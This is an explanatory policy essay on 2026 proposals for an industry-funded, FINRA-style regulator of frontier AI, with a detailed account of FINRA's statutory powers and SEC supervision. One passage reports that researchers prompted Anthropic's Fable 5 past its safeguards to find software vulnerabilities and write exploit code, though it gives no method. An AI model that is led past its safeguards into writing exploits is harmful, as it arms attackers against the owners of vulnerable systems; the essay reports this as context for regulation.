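# Designing a FINRA-like regulator for frontier AI models in the United States

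## The 2026 proposals for an industry-funded AI regulator

A FINRA-like regulator for frontier AI would be a private body funded by AI companies and supervised by a federal agency. It would write safety rules for the most capable AI models and check that developers follow them. In most versions, it would do these checks before the public can use a model. The idea is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. In 2026, a Harvard law student, Google, the chief executive of Google DeepMind and officials in the Trump administration each produced a version. None was operating as of December 6, 2026.

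Frontier models are "the most advanced AI models available at a given moment", wording that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, takes from the chipmaker Nvidia. Frontier developers are the companies that build them. Because every big release changes which models qualify, a statute or rulebook has to define the class by some measure, usually the computing power used in training, test scores, or both.

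A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. A government agency, called the supervising agency, approves the SRO's rules and reviews its decisions. FINRA is the SRO for US brokerage firms, and its supervising agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. An AI SRO would have roughly the same role for frontier AI developers.

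The federal government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. By early May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, as Goldman reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, so a company can decline.

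### Thomas's proposal and the interventions of June

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the earliest of the four versions, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare on April 29. He started from the problem of competition, in which a developer that spends longer on safety testing releases later and loses customers to rivals, and then perhaps the investors who would pay for its next model. Thomas cited Anthropic, which had dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which had cut its testing time.

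Thomas proposed that Congress create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join an SRO. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association, as that SRO. The Forum would then write rules, collect fees from its members and punish violations, subject to the agency's final say. In Thomas's example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, so its developer must run further tests before release. If the developer releases the model without running them, the Forum can suspend it and impose a fine.

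This argument depends mainly on compulsory membership. A developer loses nothing by testing for longer if its rivals must do the same, and a statute would also shield the companies from antitrust suits when they agree on standards. But the argument holds only for developers that have to join. In April, Thomas did not address foreign developers or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but he discussed both in July.

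The administration was meanwhile rethinking its hostility to AI rules. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke of a process for proving future models safe "just like an FDA drug". The executive order Trump signed on June 2 did much less. It provided for voluntary early government access to models up to 30 days before release. Trump had called off a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

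Ten days after the order, the government forced a developer to restrict its models anyway. On June 9, Anthropic had released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either form, even inside the United States, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

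Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government withdrew a capability that anyone could get elsewhere. The evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from it, although Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

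Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers could not have learned from his statement what requirements their own models would have to meet.

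On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, only as a limited preview. Accounts differ on whether the government approved the participants. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that it had approved the roughly 20 companies taking part. OpenAI wrote that it was starting small at the government's request and had "shared" the participants with officials. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. After CAISI tested the model further, OpenAI announced on July 7 that Sol would go on general release on July 9.

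Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The June 2 order ruled out mandatory licensing, which supports the official's legal point. But OpenAI was weighing the government's request two weeks after a competitor had lost its best models overnight, which would have made the request hard to refuse.

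### Google's FARO and the Hassabis essay

On June 25, the day before the Sol preview, Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) and linked to Thomas's article. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Google suggested an initial threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, in training, to be used until the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology could devise a test of what models can do.

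Each member would publish its own safety framework, covering matters such as risk thresholds, the security of unreleased models and plans for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, the member would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Independent auditors would check this once a year and report to the FARO in confidence, after the member had a chance to respond to their findings. In the early years, a member whose framework promised little could therefore pass the audit by following it. Audits against common standards, and audits of the models themselves, would come later.

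It is unclear how binding any of this would be. Google likens the FARO to bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary when he introduced the plan in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* under his own name. It called for a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on FINRA, funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above the thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Hassabis's body would test the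 models from the start for cyberattack and biology skills and for signs of deception, whereas Google's auditors would begin with company procedures.

Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release", the same period as in Trump's June order. (Some press accounts misreported the 30 days as a minimum.) Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests had met this standard, or when. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories, a power that goes well beyond anything in Google's paper.

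Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, rival laboratories and European officials before he published his proposal. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described the administration's response as "very positive" and called the improvised action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". He wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority and to be running before the end of the year.

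### The Bessent plan

On July 17, three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop an administration proposal for an independent regulator. It would vet the safety of AI models with industry input and report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The article, which Claims Journal reprinted, relied on people who spoke anonymously because the plan was not public. According to these sources, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the proposal, President Trump had not yet seen it, and the details could still change.

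The sources also said the plan served a political purpose by giving Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Wall Street firms, they said, wanted protection from AI-driven cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley wanted an end to case-by-case intervention. Neither Google nor Hassabis had suggested including the financial industry. Officials were in more of a hurry after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3, and AI stocks fell.

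Bloomberg listed three things as unclear, which together make up most of the design: what kinds of assessment the plan would require, where the money would come from, and what part the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies. The SEC's role was an especially awkward question because OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held, and so lay outside much of its usual work. The article also did not establish whether the regulator would be private. It used the phrase "independent regulatory agency", which could describe a government body, although the comparison with FINRA suggests a private one.

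Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gave a possible reason for choosing the SEC, which is that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. This is overstated, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees a comparable body for the electric grid, an example given in Google's paper. In his second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (July 30, 2026), Thomas granted that the SEC has the longest experience with this kind of oversight, but objected that it lacks both the technical expertise and the security clearances to judge an AI model's skill at cyberattack or biology.

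In the same article, Thomas revised his April plan. He replaced the proposed new agency with a supervisor built out of CAISI inside the Commerce Department, and replaced the membership fees with a levy on companies that sell computing power. The table uses this later version.

| Proposal | Supervisor | Funding | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent plan (Bloomberg, July 17) | SEC | Unknown | Unknown; Bloomberg found it closer to Trump's voluntary June order than to the export controls |
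| FARO (Google, June 25) | Left open; Commerce, Treasury and Energy are candidates | Industry | Frontier developers become members; audits of procedure first, with required audits of models possible later |
| Frontier AI Standards Body (Hassabis, July 14) | Federal, but no agency named | Mostly industry | Voluntary review at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market |
| Thomas's design (July 30) | An agency built from CAISI, within Commerce | Levy on providers of computing power | Mandatory under an act of Congress |

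The proposals that invoke FINRA differ considerably from one another. FINRA membership is mandatory, but only Thomas's proposal would require membership from the first day.

### First reactions

Most of the early praise was for Hassabis's essay rather than the administration's plan, which was not public. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, Kahn reported, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises Trump and has generally opposed licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent".

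There was less agreement than the adjectives suggest. Clark argued that outsiders should test AI systems, not that the industry should run its own regulator. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, and Altman favored an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The same article raised the fear of capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The largest laboratories already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while most startups and open-source developers do not.

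Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary review, but said it needed independent audits and a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, rejected the model outright, saying that self-regulation "is not viable" and leads to conflicts of interest. Kahn supported this concern with FINRA's record. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigators, so it is hardly a neutral judge of brokers, but FINRA's failure to label any firm is still striking.

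Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy took a middle position in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on July 23. They expected industry and the administration to converge on a FINRA-style body and thought its success would depend on design choices that had not yet been made.

Free-market groups voiced opposition in August, beginning with a constitutional objection from the Washington Legal Foundation on August 6. A week later the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalled that gaps in the performance of securities SROs had led Congress to expand the SEC's powers over them in 1975, and that authority then shifted steadily from the private regulator to the federal one. From the left, Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, accepted a narrow role for SROs in AI but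 denied that they could replace public oversight. Steele fears that a private body will keep the government out, while Cato describes the government gradually taking one over. Either could happen to an AI SRO, depending on how much power Congress gives the supervisor and how willing the supervisor is to use it.

Not all conservatives objected. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (September 3, 2026) argued that the plan might be the right fit because frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. A year earlier, the same outlet had published an argument for abolishing FINRA.

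### The stalled order

In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled and described a draft, based on accounts from two people who had seen it. The administration had circulated the draft internally in the preceding weeks. It called for an SRO for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. The draft therefore specified a private body, which Bloomberg's wording had left in doubt.

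On September 14 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, quoted the post three days later in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* and took it as a warning that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. Gadinis also described the Treasury's proposal as a FINRA for AI "that reports to a Treasury official", whereas Bloomberg had named the SEC as the overseer. The plan may have changed over the summer, or Gadinis may have been summarizing loosely, since he mentions it in one sentence and names no source. No news report appears to settle which account is correct. The SEC version is better supported because Bloomberg cited people familiar with the plan, but its report dates from July.

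On September 29 the president and six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits that does not require a new regulator. No outlet seems to have reported a revival of the draft order between then and December 6, 2026. That is weak evidence that the order has been dropped, because the public knows of the draft only through leaks, and the White House may still be working on it. But Hassabis wanted a body operating before the end of the year, and as of December 6 the administration had not publicly named a supervisor for one.

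## How FINRA gets its powers and how the SEC supervises it

FINRA is a private corporation, but its power over brokers comes from a federal law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 15A of the act lists what a private association of brokers must do to become an official regulator. Section 15(b)(8) makes it illegal for most brokers to trade without joining such an association. Section 19 gives the SEC control over the association's rules, its punishments and, in serious cases, its leaders. Congress enacted these provisions in stages between 1934 and 1983, and the industry had far more freedom at the start than it does now.

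### From the 1934 act to FINRA

Stock exchanges governed themselves long before the United States had a federal securities regulator. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) traces this tradition back more than 200 years. The 1934 act created the SEC and gave it reserve powers over the exchanges, but left most of the governing to them. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, said the exchanges would lead while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". He wanted it loaded and clean, but hoped never to use it (Frazier, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Cato Institute, August 13, 2026).

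Many securities never trade on an exchange. Dealers buy and sell them directly with one another in the over-the-counter market. In 1934, this market had no central body to oversee it. Congress responded with the Maloney Act of 1938, which added section 15A to the Securities Exchange Act to let dealers form associations and register them with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, registered in 1939.

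Joining the association was optional, but Congress let it make staying out expensive by allowing it to forbid members from offering outside dealers better terms than they offered the general public. Dealers earn part of their income from the discounts they give one another, and an outsider would have had to pay retail prices for the securities it traded. The provision, section 15A(e), is still in the U.S. Code. An AI SRO with voluntary membership would need to offer members some comparable advantage, but frontier developers do not trade with one another in a way that would provide it.

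In 1975 Congress rewrote section 19, which had covered only the SEC's powers over exchanges. The new version extended those powers to every kind of SRO and made them much stronger. Nearly all SRO rules needed the SEC's approval, and the SEC could review a wider range of punishments. Frazier adds that the SEC used informal pressure to influence the SROs.

Scholars call this shift the "federalization of self-regulation". The private body still does much of the daily work, but the federal agency increasingly decides what the rules are and whether the private body's decisions stand. The label describes the SEC's legal authority better than it describes daily practice, since FINRA's own staff still carries out thousands of examinations and investigations a year and the SEC seldom rewrites FINRA's rules.

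Even after 1975, a broker could stay out of the NASD. The SEC then had to supervise the broker itself and charged it a fee to cover the cost. Congress ended this option in a law of June 6, 1983, which took effect six months later. Section 15(b)(8), in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, now prohibits a registered broker from trading securities for customers or for itself unless it belongs to a registered association. The main exception is for brokers that trade only on an exchange they belong to, and the SEC can exempt others.

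FINRA was formed in July 2007, when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms. Until then, both bodies had regulated many large brokers. The merger needed the SEC's approval but no new act of Congress, because the NASD was already a registered association and took on more work under a new name.

Securities self-regulation was voluntary for 45 years after the Maloney Act, until Congress passed another law making it compulsory. Hassabis also wants AI review to begin as voluntary and become mandatory later. The NASD's example suggests that the move to a mandatory system can take a long time, even with an established regulator and a strong commercial reason to join.

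### What Congress requires of an association

Before the SEC can register an association, it must find that the association meets the conditions in section 15A(b). The association must be able to enforce the securities laws against its members. It must admit any registered broker, although it may turn away applicants with certain disciplinary records or without the necessary money, training or competence. Members must have fair representation in choosing the directors. At least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and have no connection with a broker. FINRA goes well beyond that minimum, with more public governors than industry governors on its board by Thomas's count.

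Other conditions require the rules to be designed to prevent fraud and protect investors and the public. The rules may not fix commissions or minimum profits, allow unfair discrimination between brokers or customers, regulate matters unrelated to the purposes of the act, or burden competition more than those purposes require. Competitors who meet to write safety rules could use the same meetings to agree on prices or keep out newcomers, and the ban on fixing prices and the limit on burdening competition address that danger. An AI statute would need similar clauses, especially because a few companies dominate the field.

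The association must also punish members who violate the federal securities statute, the SEC's regulations, or the association's own rules. The penalties range from censure and fines to suspension and expulsion.

Expulsion is so severe because section 15(b) ties SEC registration to membership in an association or exchange. When a broker applies for registration, the SEC's order does not take effect until the broker has joined one, unless the SEC exempts it. A broker that FINRA refuses to admit therefore cannot do most kinds of business, even if it is in good standing with the SEC, and neither can a member that FINRA expels.

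Congress wrote the powers of associations like FINRA into statute, and the SEC decides whether a particular association qualifies for them. People sometimes wrongly describe the SEC as handing down this authority, and Kahn came close to doing so by treating the SEC as an agency with legal authority to delegate its powers to SROs. If an association meets the conditions, the SEC "shall grant" registration. The SEC can withdraw registration only after holding a hearing and finding that the association has broken the law or failed to enforce it. FINRA also does some of its work under contract with exchanges, which pay it to watch their markets and investigate suspicious trading.

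The SEC has no general power over AI models that it could delegate to anyone. Section 15A also covers only associations of brokers and dealers, so the SEC could not register a group of AI developers under it even if it were willing to.

### How a rule takes effect

The SEC's controls are in section 19 (*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* in the U.S. Code). Section 19(b) requires FINRA to file every new rule, amendment or deletion with the SEC, along with a short statement of its basis and purpose. FINRA has usually consulted its members, investors and others before filing, so the statutory timetable covers only the last part of the process.

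Suppose FINRA wants brokers to keep customers' text messages for longer. It files the proposal on February 16, 2027, and posts it on its website the same day. The SEC has seven business days, until February 25, to send the filing back for defects of form. It can take up to 21 days if the filing is unusually long and complex and raises new issues. The SEC must also send notice of the proposal to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 15 days of the website posting. If it misses that deadline, its time to decide on the proposal is counted from the date of the posting. In this example, the Federal Register prints the notice on March 1.

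| Days after publication | Date in the example | What the SEC may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | Invites public comment |
| 30 | March 31 | May approve from this date, or earlier if it publishes a good reason |
| 45 | April 15 | Must approve, disapprove or open proceedings |
| 90 | May 30 | Must do so by this date if it has extended the deadline, with published reasons or FINRA's consent |
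| 180 | August 28 | Must make a final decision if it opened proceedings |
| 240 | October 27 | Must make a final decision if it has extended the proceedings, again with published reasons or FINRA's consent |

A simple rule can pass in about a month, but a disputed one can take eight. Even the 30-day minimum is longer than the 22 days between Fable 5's first release and its return. An AI SRO on this timetable could set lasting standards for testing but could not write a new rule in time to deal with a model already on the market.

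If the SEC misses a deadline for acting on a rule FINRA has proposed, the rule is approved by default. This protects FINRA from indefinite delay, and Congress tightened the procedure in 2010 partly for that purpose. But it also means that a private body's rule can become binding even though no official has decided in its favor. That is hard to reconcile with the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that a government body must keep final authority over private regulators. The SEC's defenders could answer that it could have rejected the rule and can still change it afterwards.

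The SEC must approve a proposed rule if it is consistent with the act and its regulations, and disapprove it if it is not. It has no general right to reject a lawful rule because it would prefer a stricter one. An AI statute with the same test would give the supervisor little power to reject a weak standard, unless Congress also specified in some detail what standards had to achieve.

#### Rules that take effect at once

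Some rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. They include interpretations of existing rules, changes to fees, and matters that concern only FINRA's administration. The SEC can add categories by regulation.

FINRA raised its charges for branch offices and registered representatives on January 1, 2026. Suppose, for example, that it files another increase in the branch charge on March 1, 2027. The new charge can apply that day. Within 60 days of the filing, the SEC can suspend the increase without a hearing if suspension appears necessary to protect investors or otherwise serves the act's purposes. If it does, it must open proceedings like those for an ordinary rule and decide whether to approve the increase. The suspension does not undo the charge for the days it was in force, and a broker cannot challenge the suspension in court.

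Before 2010, the SEC could cancel a change of this kind and make the SRO file it again. Now it can only suspend the change, and must then decide whether to approve it, which gives the SRO a clearer way to get an answer.

An AI SRO would probably rely heavily on the category for interpretations. If it had a general rule that developers must test models for dangerous biological skills, it could present each new test as an interpretation of that rule. This would let it keep pace with new models, but it would also tempt the SRO to present substantial new duties as interpretations to avoid prior approval. The supervisor would have only 60 days to notice and suspend them, and might well miss them if it had no technical staff.

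Under an emergency procedure, the SEC can also put a proposed rule into force immediately if that appears necessary to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, or safeguard securities and funds. FINRA must then promptly make the ordinary filing. This is a safer model for urgent AI rules than the interpretations that FINRA can bring into force by itself, because the public agency decides whether to act quickly.

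#### The SEC's power to rewrite rules

Section 19(c) lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules without FINRA's agreement. It can do so to ensure that FINRA is run fairly, to bring the rules into line with the act, or otherwise to further the act's purposes. The last ground is broad enough to cover most changes the SEC might want.

The procedure is demanding, however. The SEC must publish the exact text of its amendment with its reasons, let interested people comment both in writing and orally, and keep a transcript of the oral comments. When it adopts the amendment, it must identify the facts it relied on and explain its conclusions about any that were disputed. The new text becomes part of FINRA's rulebook rather than an SEC regulation, so FINRA must enforce it like any other rule.

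Thomas observes that the SEC rarely edits rules in this way, but the power still influences FINRA. If FINRA refuses to act on a problem, the SEC can write the rule itself, so FINRA has a reason to write a version its members can accept. This works much like the shotgun Douglas described. But the threat depends on the agency being able to draft a credible rule, and few agencies could yet do that for frontier AI.

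### A disciplinary case from examination to court

Suppose a brokerage firm has failed to check its customers' transfers for signs of money laundering. Money laundering was among the five issues that drew the most in FINRA fines in 2025, according to an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland described in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026).

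The case might begin with a routine examination, a complaint or a tip. In 2025, FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations of specific suspicions. Its examiners can insist on seeing the firm's records because section 15A(g) allows FINRA to bar anyone who will not agree to supply information or let it inspect their books. Frontier developers would face similar pressure to give an AI SRO access to their models if it could exclude companies that refused.

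If the examiners find a serious problem, they refer it to FINRA's enforcement staff. Most cases end in a settlement, in which the firm accepts a penalty without a hearing. If the firm refuses to settle, the enforcement staff files a complaint with FINRA's Office of Hearing Officers. The hearing officers are separate from the enforcement staff but also work for FINRA. A hearing panel usually consists of one hearing officer and two people with experience in the industry.

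Section 15A(h) of the Securities Exchange Act sets minimum standards for FINRA's disciplinary hearings. FINRA must bring specific charges, give the firm notice and a chance to defend itself, and keep a record. If the panel imposes a penalty, it must state what the firm did, which provision it violated, and why the penalty is appropriate. FINRA can suspend a firm before a hearing in a few situations, such as when the firm's weak finances endanger its customers, but it must then offer a hearing promptly.

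In this example, the panel fines the firm $500,000 and forbids it to open new accounts for three months. The firm appeals to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which has members from inside and outside the industry. The council can reduce or increase the penalty. It also maintains the guidelines that hearing panels use to choose penalties. FINRA's board may choose to review the case after the council. If it does not, the council's decision is FINRA's final decision.

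Section 19(d) requires FINRA to notify the SEC promptly of every final penalty. The firm has 30 days to ask for a review, and the SEC can also start one on its own initiative. Under FINRA's rules, applying for review automatically suspends the fine and the ban on new accounts. An expulsion, or a bar on an individual, would remain in force unless the SEC ordered a stay, and the act requires the SEC to have a fast procedure for deciding on stays in appropriate cases.

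Under section 19(e), the SEC decides whether the firm did what FINRA found it did, whether that violated the rules, and whether FINRA applied the rules consistently with the purposes of the act. It can do this on FINRA's record, without hearing the witnesses again. If the answer to any of these questions is no, the SEC must set the penalty aside. Otherwise, it can uphold the penalty, or reduce it if it is excessive, oppressive or an unnecessary burden on competition. It can also return the case to FINRA.

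The SEC cannot increase the penalty in this review. If it thinks FINRA was too lenient, it has to bring its own case against the firm. The appeal therefore protects brokers from overly harsh penalties, but it does little for investors when FINRA is lenient, because there is no appeal if FINRA imposes no penalty.

Section 19(f) sets a separate test for decisions to refuse membership, bar a person from working for members, or restrict access to FINRA's services. The SEC asks whether FINRA's stated grounds are true, whether the decision followed FINRA's rules, and whether those rules are consistent with the act. If FINRA fails on any point, or has burdened competition unnecessarily, the SEC must overturn the decision and order FINRA to admit the applicant or restore access. These cases are the closest counterpart to a dispute over a blocked AI model, since in both a private body keeps a company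 out of the market.

A firm that loses before the SEC has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court reviews the SEC's order, so the firm is challenging a government decision. That ordinarily answers part of the constitutional objection to private enforcement, but less fully when a penalty has already put the firm out of business. Frazier recounts that in 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

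Section 19 sets strict deadlines for the SEC's decisions on rules but none for its decisions on disciplinary appeals. A broker can wait for a ruling on a fine, but if a model is blocked, a rival might overtake the developer before the supervisor rules, and winning the appeal would then be worth very little. The lack of a deadline for appeals is among the parts of the FINRA system least suitable for copying unchanged.

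### The SEC's power over FINRA itself

Section 19(g) requires FINRA to obey the act, the SEC's regulations and its own rules, and to enforce them against its members unless it has a "reasonable justification or excuse". FINRA cannot drop these responsibilities on its own, but the SEC can relieve it of particular ones by regulation.

If FINRA neglects this duty, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year, or revoke its registration. Section 19(h) grants these powers and requires the SEC to hold a hearing before using them. The SEC can also censure or remove a FINRA officer or director who has willfully broken the rules, failed without good reason to enforce them, or abused his or her authority. It can also suspend or expel a member firm, or bar an individual from the industry, without going through FINRA.

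Revoking FINRA's registration is the most severe of these sanctions and the hardest to use. Nearly every broker needs to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. If the SEC revoked its registration, about 3,200 firms would lose their legal basis for doing business unless the SEC exempted them, and the SEC would have to take over the work of thousands of examiners and other staff. In practice the SEC relies on lesser measures, as in 1996, when it censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers on the Nasdaq market. An AI SRO with a monopoly would be equally hard to close. Its supervisor would need penalties it could carry out, and removing individual leaders is probably the most useful of those in the 1934 act.

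"Reasonable justification or excuse" also leaves FINRA much room for judgment. It can argue that limited staff forced it to put other cases first, and the SEC will often find it hard to prove otherwise. The duty works much better against an SRO that ignores a known and serious violation than against one that seldom looks for violations.

Congress oversees both the SEC and FINRA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how well the SEC supervises FINRA.

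### FINRA's size, money and tax status

FINRA is a large organization by any standard. Its latest annual report gives these figures for 2025:

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Member firms | About 3,200 |
| Registered individuals | More than 630,000 |
| Employees at year-end | About 3,700, down from 4,200 a year earlier |
| Net revenues, including fines | $1,740.6 million |
| Expenses | $1,715.6 million |
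| Fines | $77.6 million |
| Compensation ordered for investors | $17.1 million |
| Firms expelled | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 235 |

The fall in staff came mostly from a voluntary buyout and a reorganization. The expenses include those of subsidiaries, among them the company that runs the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US stocks and options. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) lists planned operating expenses of $1,224.1 million, excluding subsidiaries. This smaller figure is the better guide to what FINRA's own regulatory work costs.

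About 60 percent of FINRA's operating revenue in 2025 came from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on a firm's income, its trading and the number of people it registers. Another 23 percent came from charges for particular services, such as qualification exams, and 17 percent from contracts, mostly with other regulators. FINRA collected more than it needed and approved $150 million in rebates to its members.

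The industry has also paid for the SEC. FINRA's 2025 accounts included $881.3 million in charges on trades, which it collects from firms and passes on to the Treasury to recover what the government spends on regulating the securities markets. The amount varies a good deal. For example, the SEC cut the rate to zero in May 2025. The AI proposals concentrate on funding the private body, but the government agency supervising it would need money too. Charging the industry is one way to raise it without leaving the whole cost to taxpayers.

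Fines made up less than 5 percent of FINRA's net revenues. FINRA prepares its operating budget as if it will collect no fines, and it does not consider them when it sets pay. Its board or finance committee must approve each use of the money. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $62.3 million of eligible spending on capital and strategic projects and $22.6 million on education and training. These rules weaken any incentive to punish firms to raise revenue, but they do not address the risk that a regulator funded by its members will punish them too little.

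Fines rose from $66.0 million in 2024, but the number of disciplinary cases fell from 552 to 431, by Eversheds Sutherland's count. The totals alone don't show whether cases fell because brokers behaved better, because FINRA settled more problems informally, or because it became less strict.

FINRA is a nonprofit exempt from tax under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. People often mistake it for a charity under section 501(c)(3). ProPublica's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax filings, lists FINRA under section 501(c)(6) and notes that donors cannot deduct gifts to it. FINRA's educational foundation is not a 501(c)(3) charity either, since it falls under section 501(c)(4). FINRA's tax category groups it with organizations that serve an industry, but this does not show that it favors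 brokers. Its duties to the public come from the SEC's supervision and from the Exchange Act, which requires its rules to protect investors whatever its tax status.

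## What the president could set up alone and what needs an act of Congress

An AI SRO created by executive order would lack a statute like the Securities Exchange Act. A president could have agencies test models by agreement, encourage developers to form a private standards body, give that body some protection from antitrust suits, and favor its members when the government buys AI. But no existing law would let the president make membership mandatory for every developer or give the body's rules legal force.

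### Why securities law does not reach AI developers

AI developers cannot use Section 15A because it covers only brokers and dealers. The SEC can exempt firms from the Exchange Act but cannot extend the act to another industry.

The SEC does gain some authority over a developer that sells shares to the public. The company must describe its business and main risks in a registration statement, then file regular reports. Suppose it knows that its new model can break into bank networks, and that a government ban would destroy much of its revenue. It would have to tell investors about a risk of that size, and the SEC could sue if it hid it. But if the company disclosed the danger in full, the SEC could not stop the release. Congress decided in 1933 that companies should give investors the facts, and did not ask officials to judge the quality of their products.

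The SEC might try to have the stock exchanges, which are also SROs, require safety audits of every AI company they list, but courts have rejected similar attempts. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an SEC rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that cut their shareholders' voting rights. In 2024 the appeals court in New Orleans threw out Nasdaq's rules on disclosing the diversity of company boards, which the SEC had approved, because they had too little to do with the purposes of the Exchange Act. Model safety is probably further from those purposes than voting rights or board diversity, and a listing rule would not cover privately held developers. The Bessent plan would need new legislation to give the SEC more than an informal role.

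### The June 2 executive order

The president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies. To bind a private company, the president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills.

The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, stays well within that limit. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early.

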